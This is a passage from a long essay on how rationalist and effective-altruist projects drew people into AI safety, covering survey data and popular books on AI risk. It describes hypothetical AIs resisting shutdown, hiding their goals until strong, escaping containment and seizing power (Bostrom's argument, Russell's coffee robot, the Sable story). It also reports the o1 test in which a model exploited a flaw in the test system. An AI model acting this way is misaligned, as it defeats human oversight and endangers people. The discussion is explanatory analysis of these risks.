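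Conversations seem to have mattered more than reading. On the one measure that allows a comparison, specific people received about 30% of the credit and written works about 15%. University groups received between 65% and 75% of the credit given to groups, and four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received around half.

Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. These tended to draw more negative reactions than the rest, with some exceptions, even though the sample consisted of people who had stayed involved.

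Cost changes the order considerably. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from the nonprofit that runs Less Wrong, includes Open Philanthropy's estimates of what each weighted point had cost:

| Project | Cost per weighted point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, the mathematics camp | $9 |
| Less Wrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
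| CFAR | $273 |

SPARC looks cheap partly because volunteers did most of the work and the estimate excludes the value of their time. Even so, if the aim was to recruit people, a website and a summer camp for teenagers were much better value than CFAR's other programmes.

### A survey that anyone could join

The annual survey of effective altruists is a useful comparison because people did not need an invitation to take it. In the *EA Survey 2020*, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. The most common source was a personal contact (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours (12.8%) and books, articles or blog posts (9%).

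Personal contacts were also the most common route in Open Philanthropy's sample, where another person had some part in 36% of first encounters. Open Philanthropy didn't always credit that person. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter novel in passing, and the respondent loved it and then spent months reading Less Wrong, Rose credited the novel.

The two surveys gave broadly similar results, but somewhat more of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come through Less Wrong and the novel. This may be because Yudkowsky's writing was especially good at attracting able people, or because advisers who knew the rationality community recommended people from it.

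Less Wrong was once the main way people came into effective altruism. In the 2014 round of the open survey, 39% of respondents had first heard of the movement there, but over the next decade that share fell to single digits. In 2020, men were more likely than other respondents to say the site had been important in getting them involved.

Open surveys can overcount people who follow the organisations that promote them. A quarter of the 2020 respondents reached the questionnaire through a link from 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share of respondents who first encountered the movement through 80,000 Hours from 12.8% to about 8%. This overcorrects, because people who discovered the movement there are likely to hear about the survey there too.

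### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated the survey in 2023. Respondents included staff at AI companies and at research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's programme for bringing people into the field, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

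Of the 329 people in her table, 37 (11%) named Yudkowsky's writing, unprompted, among their four main influences. The share was 25% for university groups, 20% for 80,000 Hours, and 4% each for Bostrom's writing and Less Wrong. CFAR isn't in the table, probably because the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when its workshops had stopped.

The same respondents later chose four influences from a list. The next table shows how many people named each influence in both parts, with the second column rounded to the nearest five.

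| Influence | Without a list | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| Less Wrong | 12 | 40 |

The figure for Yudkowsky hardly changes when people are shown a list, so those he influenced apparently remember it without prompting. The figure for Less Wrong more than triples. People may have forgotten a website they read every week until they saw its name, or they may have picked things they liked from the list.

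That difference matters when someone uses the figures to raise money. Lightcone divided the numbers from the list by each organisation's budget and came out ahead, with 6.8 mentions per million dollars against 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, though it admitted that this was an abuse of numbers. With the unprompted answers, Lightcone drops to about 1.9 and 80,000 Hours to 3.4, which moves Lightcone from first to last among the four projects it compared.

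The surveys give a very rough estimate of how many people the writing brought in. If the field has a thousand people and 11% of them would name Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences, that is about 110 people. But the respondents were not a random sample of the field, some of them didn't work on AI, and people who named the writing as an influence might have entered the field without it.

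### Whether they would have come anyway

The researcher Neel Nanda discovered Less Wrong and effective altruism through the Harry Potter novel, which he read at 14. At 17 or 18 he went to the European camp that CFAR had started. He then joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try it even though he wasn't certain about it, and put him in touch with people working in the field. After three internships he took a job at Anthropic, and he now does research at Google DeepMind.

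The novel, the camp, the student group and the careers service could each count Nanda as a success, so adding up their claims would count him four times. His account also can't show what he would have done if one of the four had been missing.

Ryan Kidd, who directs the training programme MATS, also read the novel and Less Wrong at school, but they did not make him expect advanced AI soon. He came back to the idea around 2020 through effective altruism. He ranks the novel fourth among his influences, behind a university group, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, started with *Superintelligence*, which someone gave him in his first week at university in 2015.

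Bergal chose these stories to show what had worked, and the surveys are also skewed toward successes, though less so. Rose called the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". Someone who tried Less Wrong, disliked the people there and went on to study something else would not have been invited to respond. The 2020 survey was also best at detecting influences from about 2015 to 2018, so it probably undercounts people who read the essays as they came out.

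Another weakness is that the survey relied on memory. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 of the 2020 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one organisation, author or group among the most important influences on their lives, but when later choosing from the list, they preferred a different one that they hadn't put in their top four. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a major funder that could see their names.

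People might also hide the novel's influence. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that he still meets bright students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who work on AI safety and publicly credit an adviser for that choice, but admit in private that it was the fan fiction. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a survey could underestimate the novel's influence as easily as overestimate it.

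The biggest gap is how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. A teenager who enjoys a very long novel about scientific reasoning is already unusual, and might have found AI safety through a university course or the news. If the writing made each of the 110 people 30 percentage points more likely to enter the field, it produced the equivalent of 33 careers. If the increase was 5 points, it produced the equivalent of five or six, and the surveys don't show which figure is closer.

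80,000 Hours uses similar arithmetic for BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of its former students have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though 80,000 Hours states it openly.

### The AI companies

These projects also reached founders and investors who went on to build advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, who started DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, has said in interviews that he and Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference partly in the hope of meeting Peter Thiel, then one of the institute's main donors. Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first big investor.

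Jaan Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's essays got him interested in AI risk. He paid for students to attend CFAR's workshops, and Anthropic named him as the lead investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI should not exist, but he was there when the company began and knew about its founding firsthand.

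In its fundraising appeal, Lightcone made the broader claim that ideas from Less Wrong had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Lightcone was asking for donations, so it had a reason to emphasize its influence. Even if the claim is true, those ideas did not necessarily lead people to work on safety. An ambitious reader could believe Yudkowsky about how powerful AI might become, ignore his warning and decide to build it.

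Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey shows how differently people saw AI companies then. OpenAI ranked in the second group of influences because its employees said working there had increased the good they expected to do, and Open Philanthropy gave many of those employees high weights. The survey therefore counted a job at OpenAI as a success for AI safety. Soon afterwards, several OpenAI employees left to form Anthropic.

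The favourable reading is that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, and the projects made it more likely that the builders would know about the danger and employ people to study it. Supporters of this reading have in mind research like Nanda's work at Anthropic and DeepMind on understanding what happens inside AI models. Without Yudkowsky and the institute, the same companies might have started a few years later with no staff who took the risk seriously.

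80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the AI safety field has done more harm than good because its warnings drew attention to how much money AI could make. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, shares part of this worry. He wrote in the appeal that his wider community had probably done harm comparable in size to the good it had done, and that he couldn't tell which was larger.

Defenders of training programmes sometimes answer that adding equal numbers of people to capabilities and safety work still improves the balance between them. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe, adding 500 to each group lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a fair answer about ordinary employees, provided the balance between the two groups matters more than the speed of progress. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about DeepMind, because introducing a founder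 to an investor at the right moment can start a company and prompt rivals to try to catch it.

How much that introduction mattered depends on how long DeepMind would otherwise have waited for money. In 2010 hardly any investor would pay for research into general AI. Two years later neural networks became much better at recognizing images, and large technology companies began competing to hire the people who understood them. The institute may therefore have brought DeepMind's start forward by only a couple of years. Whether a later start would have made the world safer depends on what the few people then working on AI risk could have done with the extra time, before anyone had built the kind of system they now study.

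## Books and long articles for general readers, 2013 to 2020

Yudkowsky planned to teach people to reason before explaining AI risk to them. Between 2013 and 2020, several writers made the case for AI risk to general readers without teaching them to reason first. If those readers could follow the argument, the lessons may not have been necessary.

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published one of the early books, *Our Final Invention*, in 2013. He wrote for readers with no technical knowledge and drew on interviews with researchers and thinkers, including Yudkowsky. He opened with an imagined AI, the Busy Child, which improves itself on a sealed-off supercomputer and then looks for a way out. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that existing AI had no drive to preserve itself or acquire resources, but thought Barrat was right to ask whether that could change. The book did fairly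 well, but Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a much harder book published nine months later, had far more influence.

### The long argument in *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He had met many of its ideas in the 1990s in an online group of people who hoped technology would transform humanity. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. MIRI's staff knew the book before it came out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from that period, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser mentions starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft. He also says MIRI had left rationality training to groups such as CFAR.

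Bostrom expected readers to be comfortable with a long abstract argument. His publisher advertised the paperback, Bostrom (2016), as suitable for the general reader because he explained his terms, but the Daily Telegraph's reviewer called the book "a hard read". The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers will probably build a machine that matches people in general ability, though nobody knows when.
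2. The machine could then help to improve itself, and might go from human level to far beyond it quickly.
3. The first project to get there could gain a lead that no rival can close.
4. Great intelligence can serve almost any final goal.
5. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources.
6. While it is still weak, a machine with a bad goal has reason to behave well, so testing may not expose it.
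7. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that would be safe in such a machine.

His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. More metal means more paperclips, so it takes all the metal it can get. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. People are also in the way and their bodies contain useful atoms, so it has a reason to harm them even though it doesn't hate them.

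Bostrom argues that asking for a limited number of paperclips does not solve the problem. Suppose a machine told to make exactly one million has finished and calculates a 99.9% probability that its count is right. Recounting with better instruments would raise that to 99.99%. Since nothing else counts towards its goal, the machine would use any amount of the planet's resources for that small gain, and it could always add another decimal place. A designer could tell it to stop at 99.9%, but would then have to be sure that the instructions had no other gap.

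The second step of the argument is the one that critics most often doubted. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort going into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard the next improvement is to make. The result depends on what happens to *O* and *R* as the machine gets cleverer.

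| Who does the work | Difficulty of each improvement | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a steady rate | Stays the same | Steady |
| The machine, working harder as it gets cleverer | Stays the same | Faster and faster, like compound interest |
| The machine, working harder as it gets cleverer | Rises in proportion to its intelligence | Steady |

In the last row, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, so there is no intelligence explosion. Bostrom gave reasons to think that the difficulty might be low around the human level, but nobody had measured it. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2008 partly about how large this difficulty would be.

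### Who read it

*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. By the end of 2020 it had sold over 250,000 copies, and coverage of it had reached more than seven million people online, according to Oxford's submission to REF 2021, a national assessment that affects how much research funding British universities receive. Oxford had a reason to count generously, but even a fraction of that audience is far larger than the 1,900 guests CFAR hosted in eight years.

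Holden Karnofsky was among those who changed their minds in this period. In 2012 he had complained that the Institute's argument skipped important steps. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his biggest question had been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He had assumed that the experts had good reasons but weren't bothering to explain them. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how people responded to *Superintelligence* and hearing about a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

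Karnofsky already knew about probability and scope when he rejected the Institute's case, so those lessons can't explain why he later changed his mind. Most of what he learned was about the experts. He was only one reader, but he helped direct a very large sum of money, and Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk partly because of his new view.

### Telling it as a story

In January 2015 Tim Urban covered much of the same ground on his blog, Wait But Why, in two long articles full of jokes and stick figures. He assumed that his readers had seen films about evil robots but had thought no further about the subject. In the first article, which Gizmodo Australia republished, he explained accelerating progress by imagining a man from 1750 who visits the present and dies of shock.

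Urban taught readers a little about biases in three paragraphs, then returned to AI. He said that films had made AI seem silly, that people struggle to believe in things they haven't seen, and that everyday life crowds out big questions.

The second article includes a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to produce handwritten advertising cards. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, against company rules, so that it can learn slang. A month later every human suddenly dies, and Turry starts turning the Earth into paper and pens. The story is a version of Bostrom's paperclip maker, and readers can follow it without knowing the names of the theses it illustrates.

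The plot also makes the weak points in the argument harder to notice. Urban simply states that Turry becomes vastly cleverer than people within weeks, and a reader caught up in the story may not ask how hard it would be to make an AI more intelligent. He also expected too much caution on one point. In the story, all AI companies keep self-learning systems off the internet, but real companies now routinely connect theirs.

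Urban also relied on surveys of experts. In one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Urban added his own estimate of 20 more years to reach superintelligence and presented the result, 2060, as the central expert view. But fewer than a third of those surveyed had replied, and many who did were attending a conference on general AI, which people who thought such AI impossible were unlikely to attend.

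Readers had shared the first article about 22,000 times on social media by the time the second came out. Knowledge at Wharton listed Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, began *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story too. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus, earns money with it through online piecework, moves into films and news, and ends up running the world. The team keeps control of the machine throughout, so the danger is what a few people could do with it. Tegmark then describes a dozen possible futures, some pleasant, and asks readers which they would want. Readers can enjoy that question and still doubt that extinction is likely, so they have to accept less than they would for Bostrom's argument. Barack Obama named the book among his favourites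 of 2018.

### Russell's shorter route

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that his field was wrong to build machines that find the best way to achieve a fixed objective given to them by people. This works only if the objective is right, and people are bad at saying what they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

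Russell assumed that readers knew the Midas story and had used social media. Companies had set their software to maximise clicks, which it can do by showing people what they like or by gradually changing them until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought the software had learned to push users towards more extreme opinions. Researchers still dispute how much of this happened, but readers can understand how it might happen without first imagining a machine cleverer than a person.

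Russell also describes a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a fear of death, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a capable enough robot would have a reason to disable its own off-switch.

Bostrom and Russell answer the same questions, but Russell's answers are closer to what most people already believe.

| Question | Bostrom | Russell |
|---|---|---|
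| Why would the machine have a harmful goal? | Nearly any goal can go with high intelligence, and few are safe for people | Someone left something out of the instructions |
| Why would it resist correction? | Nearly any goal gives it reasons to survive and gain power | It can't finish the job if it is off |
| Why couldn't people stop it? | It may improve very fast and hide its aims until it is strong | A machine more capable than people could block them |

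Russell's argument does not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, a single machine that far surpasses all others, or a survey of possible minds. Readers therefore need fewer steps to get from what they already believe to his conclusion, which in Yudkowsky's terms is a shorter inferential distance.

Russell's social media example needs less argument partly because it establishes less. A reader who accepts it has accepted that badly chosen objectives cause harm, but not that they could lead to human extinction. For that conclusion, Russell also needs machines that outdo people at nearly everything, and companies that fail to correct the objective after the early mistakes. A sceptic can fairly say that engineers fix faulty products all the time, though Russell would answer that they can't fix a machine that is able to stop them.

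### The arithmetic of the off-switch

Russell's remedy was to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He used a small calculation to show that such a machine has a reason to leave its off-switch alone.

A robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. It doesn't know how she would feel about it, and considers every value from −40 (she would hate it) to +60 (she would love it) equally likely. The average is +10, so booking at once is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0.

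The robot could also propose the booking and let her switch it off if she objects. There is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth more than 0 to her, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% she stops the robot and the result is 0:

$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$$

Waiting is worth 18 and going ahead is worth 10, so the robot does better by leaving her able to switch it off. If it were certain that she would like the hotel, it would gain nothing by waiting, and a machine with a fixed objective is always in that position.

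The calculation assumes that she knows her own mind. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. The bad hotels are worth −20 on average, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 30 \times (1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20) \times e = 18 - 26e$$

Waiting is worth 11.5 if she is wrong a quarter of the time, so the robot should still defer. If she is wrong a third of the time, waiting is worth only about 9.3, and the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. People often misjudge what is good for them, so a machine that learns this might have less reason to defer to them.

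The Guardian's reviewer called *Human Compatible* the most important book on AI that year. The Times's reviewer thought it was not quite the popular book the subject needed, because the technical parts were too hard and the philosophical parts too easy. In 2021 Russell presented the argument to a much wider audience in the BBC's annual Reith Lectures on radio.

### Ord's table

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, treated AI as one danger among many in *The Precipice* (2020). His readers needed to know almost nothing about computers. The best-known page is a table of his estimates of the chance that each danger will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. Some of them were:

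| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |

Ord's table puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, which gets readers' attention, and it lets them compare causes without learning a formula. But geologists and astronomers have records of past eruptions and impacts, while the figure of 1 in 10 for AI rests on Ord's judgement. One could reach it by assuming a 50% chance that machines surpass people this century and a 20% chance of disaster if they do. Someone who put both at 10% would get 1 in 100. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, but readers can easily forget this when they look at the table.

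### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers thought all this was a distraction. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in a February 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he could do nothing productive about it now. He made the same comparison at a conference a year later and thought job losses were the more serious concern, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

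Ng pointed out that translation software had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different methods. Later progress has undercut this conclusion. AI systems now translate well, write software and prove difficult theorems, using methods developed directly from those Ng was using. They do need far more text than a person does, as he said, but developers have been able to find enough of it.

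His remark about evil machines did not apply to Bostrom or Russell, since neither expected a machine to become evil or conscious. Russell made a better comparison to Mars when he said that AI companies were behaving like people who plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone will breathe.

### Etzioni's survey and the answer to it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts a single question. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it, would arrive, and 80 replied.

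| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni grouped together the 92.5% of respondents who chose either of the last two answers. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and reported that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, though he was one of the best-known people worried about AI. Bostrom also expected superintelligence to take longer than the experts he surveyed did. A distant danger can still deserve work, as climate change does.

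Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had in fact asked about harm. More than half of the much-cited AI researchers who answered him gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That is better evidence on the question, though only 29 of the 100 researchers he approached replied, and "bad" covers a lot besides extinction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work but did not give up his view.

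The fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right, since nothing that fits Bostrom's definition had arrived by March 2026. The longer forecasts now look much less reliable. Most of Etzioni's other evidence of AI's limits is out of date. He told Inverse that no team had scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test, but his own institute's program passed 90% in 2019. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he gave a student preparing for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as an example of learning without millions of labelled cases. By 2023 a chatbot could outscore most students on it.

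In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander listed prominent AI researchers who had been worried about AI risk all along. He argued that they and the sceptics disagreed less than readers would think from the headlines. The worried researchers wanted a few capable people to start working on the problem without anyone panicking, and many sceptics would have accepted that.

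### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker reached more readers than most AI researchers. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In his view, evolution produced both together in humans, but an engineer can build one without the other. Bostrom would agree with most of this. But he claims that a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal, as the coffee robot does, so removing the desire to dominate would not be enough.

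Pinker's reply to the paperclip story is harder to dismiss. He found it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge of everything without testing it, and equally absurd that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would fail to understand what its makers had meant. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made a related objection to Russell's book, arguing that real intelligence would come with common sense and social judgement.

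Later progress supports Pinker on one of these points. Chatbots usually understand what people mean by a request, much better than the literal-minded machines in the stories. That doesn't settle the matter, because Bostrom had argued that a machine might understand what its makers intended and still pursue the goal it actually had. Pinker was too confident about testing. Companies now give AI systems access to the internet and to people's computers, even though their own researchers cannot fully explain how the systems work.

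### What the American public thought in 2018

Dafoe and the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who both worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018. They reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Eighty-two percent agreed that AI and robots needed careful management, but *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that people had only low to moderate trust in the governments and companies that would have to manage them.

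The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, while AI researchers in a separate survey had given it a 50% chance by 2061. The public's estimate seemed naive then, though it seems less so now. The question's wording probably didn't cause the gap, because a pilot survey with a different definition had given similar results, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*.

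When American adults were asked what such machines would do to humanity, 34% expected harm and 26% expected good. The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. That 12% represents about 30 million people. Oxford put worldwide sales of *Superintelligence* at "over 250,000" by the end of 2020, more than two years after the survey, so probably very few of those people got the idea of extinction from the book. They more likely got it from films, news reports or the wording of the option.

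Yet these people did not treat AI as urgent. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about 15 global dangers over the next ten years, respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging, even though the typical respondent gave better than even odds that machines would outdo people at almost every job within a decade. Yudkowsky might have called this a failure to follow a belief to its consequences. One would also expect these answers from people who had never considered either question before the survey.

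## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the 2025 book and its first year

MIRI left most of this popular writing to others. By its own account, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities such as Less Wrong. In 2013 it turned to the mathematics of aligning very capable AI, and in 2017 to research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, which he called "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fools' joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but it opened by declaring that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

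### Why MIRI turned to the public

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. MIRI thought this very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

One reason was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI had also lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time.

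Meanwhile, people outside the field had started to listen. In March 2023, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. It was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of three leading AI companies, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum that year by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

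MIRI was also surprised by how reasonably many non-specialists reacted when they first heard about AI risk. Most of these people had presumably had no lessons in scope or probability, which casts some doubt on the original plan to teach those first. But many had used ChatGPT or read about it, so they may have needed fewer steps of reasoning to understand the risk than the people who ignored the Institute's appeals in 2004. Their reactions therefore don't show that the lessons were unnecessary when Yudkowsky wrote them.

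Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader of the announcement worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, real or not, people might stop believing MIRI about anything else.

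In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy with the objective "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and the voters they answer to, mostly with introductory material. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic. It refused, partly because other organisations were already giving a watered-down version of the message, and partly because it thought audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them.

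MIRI planned a short book for general readers and a website for the finer points. It was also hiring writers, and had the impression that explaining AI risk to a good writer was easier than teaching someone who already agreed to write well. In 2011 Yudkowsky had told John Baez that a reader needed at least a month for the background lessons alone.

### An argument without the lessons

Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. A New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), described the book as a mass-market version of his message. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence here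 means a mind far more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning.

The argument starts with how companies make AI. A language model is a very long list of numbers, which begin as random values. Training software gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and then moves each number slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely:

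$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *w* is one of the numbers, *L* measures how wrong the prediction was, and *η* sets the size of the step. Engineers write this rule and choose the text, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers that result or can tell from reading them what the model will do. The authors therefore say that companies grow an AI instead of designing it.

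The book's explanation of machine learning seems to work well for newcomers. Williams (2026), who writes mainly about the environment, said in *Book review* that it explained the subject in ways he hadn't entirely grasped before, though the book as a whole didn't persuade him.

Next, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training a machine to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants things. Its example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers asked the model to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden file, but by mistake they had not started that computer. The model found a gap in the system that ran the test, started the computer itself and had it return the file. cipher, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review, part 2*, pointed out that the testers had told the model to hack. That is a good reason not to read malice into the story,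 but the book uses it to show persistence, and the model did get round an obstacle that nobody had planned.

The book then argues that nobody can be sure what a trained machine will want. Evolution "trained" people to survive and have children, which gave them a taste for sweet things because sugar provided energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who had watched early humans looking for fruit could hardly have predicted that. Similarly, an AI that learns to please its users might come to want something that was merely correlated with pleasing them during training.

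An obvious weak point in the comparison is that engineers can test an AI and retrain it, while nobody was checking and correcting the results of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer, as Bostrom did, that an AI that behaves well while it is weak may not do so once it is strong.

The authors use other stories where the Sequences used lessons:

| What the reader has to accept | Earlier lesson | Comparison in the book |
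|---|---|---|
| A clever mind need not share human values | The range of possible minds | Birdlike aliens who care deeply that a nest holds a prime number of stones |
| A danger can be real even if it sounds absurd | Feelings are a poor guide to risk | Aztec soldiers who can't believe that strangers own a stick that kills whoever they point it at |
| People can predict an outcome without knowing the route | Probability | An ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can follow its molecules |

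Readers can understand these comparisons in minutes, but they are hard to check. Someone who has learned Bayes' theorem can ask how much a piece of evidence should change their mind. The ice cube comparison gives readers no similar test, and it assumes the disputed point, that the outcome of superintelligence is as predictable as melting ice. We can predict that ice will melt because people have seen it happen many times, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

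### One possible disaster, and the demand to stop

The authors think that people would lose a conflict with a much more capable machine, and the middle of the book tells a story of how this could happen. A company trains an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of the company's computers, gets money and recruits people to work for it. Later it releases a virus that causes cancer, and the survivors give AI more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander notes that the authors present this as only one possible example. This caveat matters because Yudkowsky had doubts in 2009 about using fiction to discuss the future.

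The last part compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch. An AI too weak to take over can have flaws without killing anyone, but the first one strong enough to take over has to be built correctly. It also compares today's AI engineers to alchemists, who had recipes but no theory of why they worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every country has to stop trying to build superhuman AI, because one project anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want governments to be ready to bomb a data centre that defies the ban. Williams thought their confidence "mysteriously" disappeared when they came to practical suggestions. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, called the plan to monitor chips draconian. MIRI has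 since drafted a sample treaty, which it describes in *Announcing* (2026).

### Sales and praise

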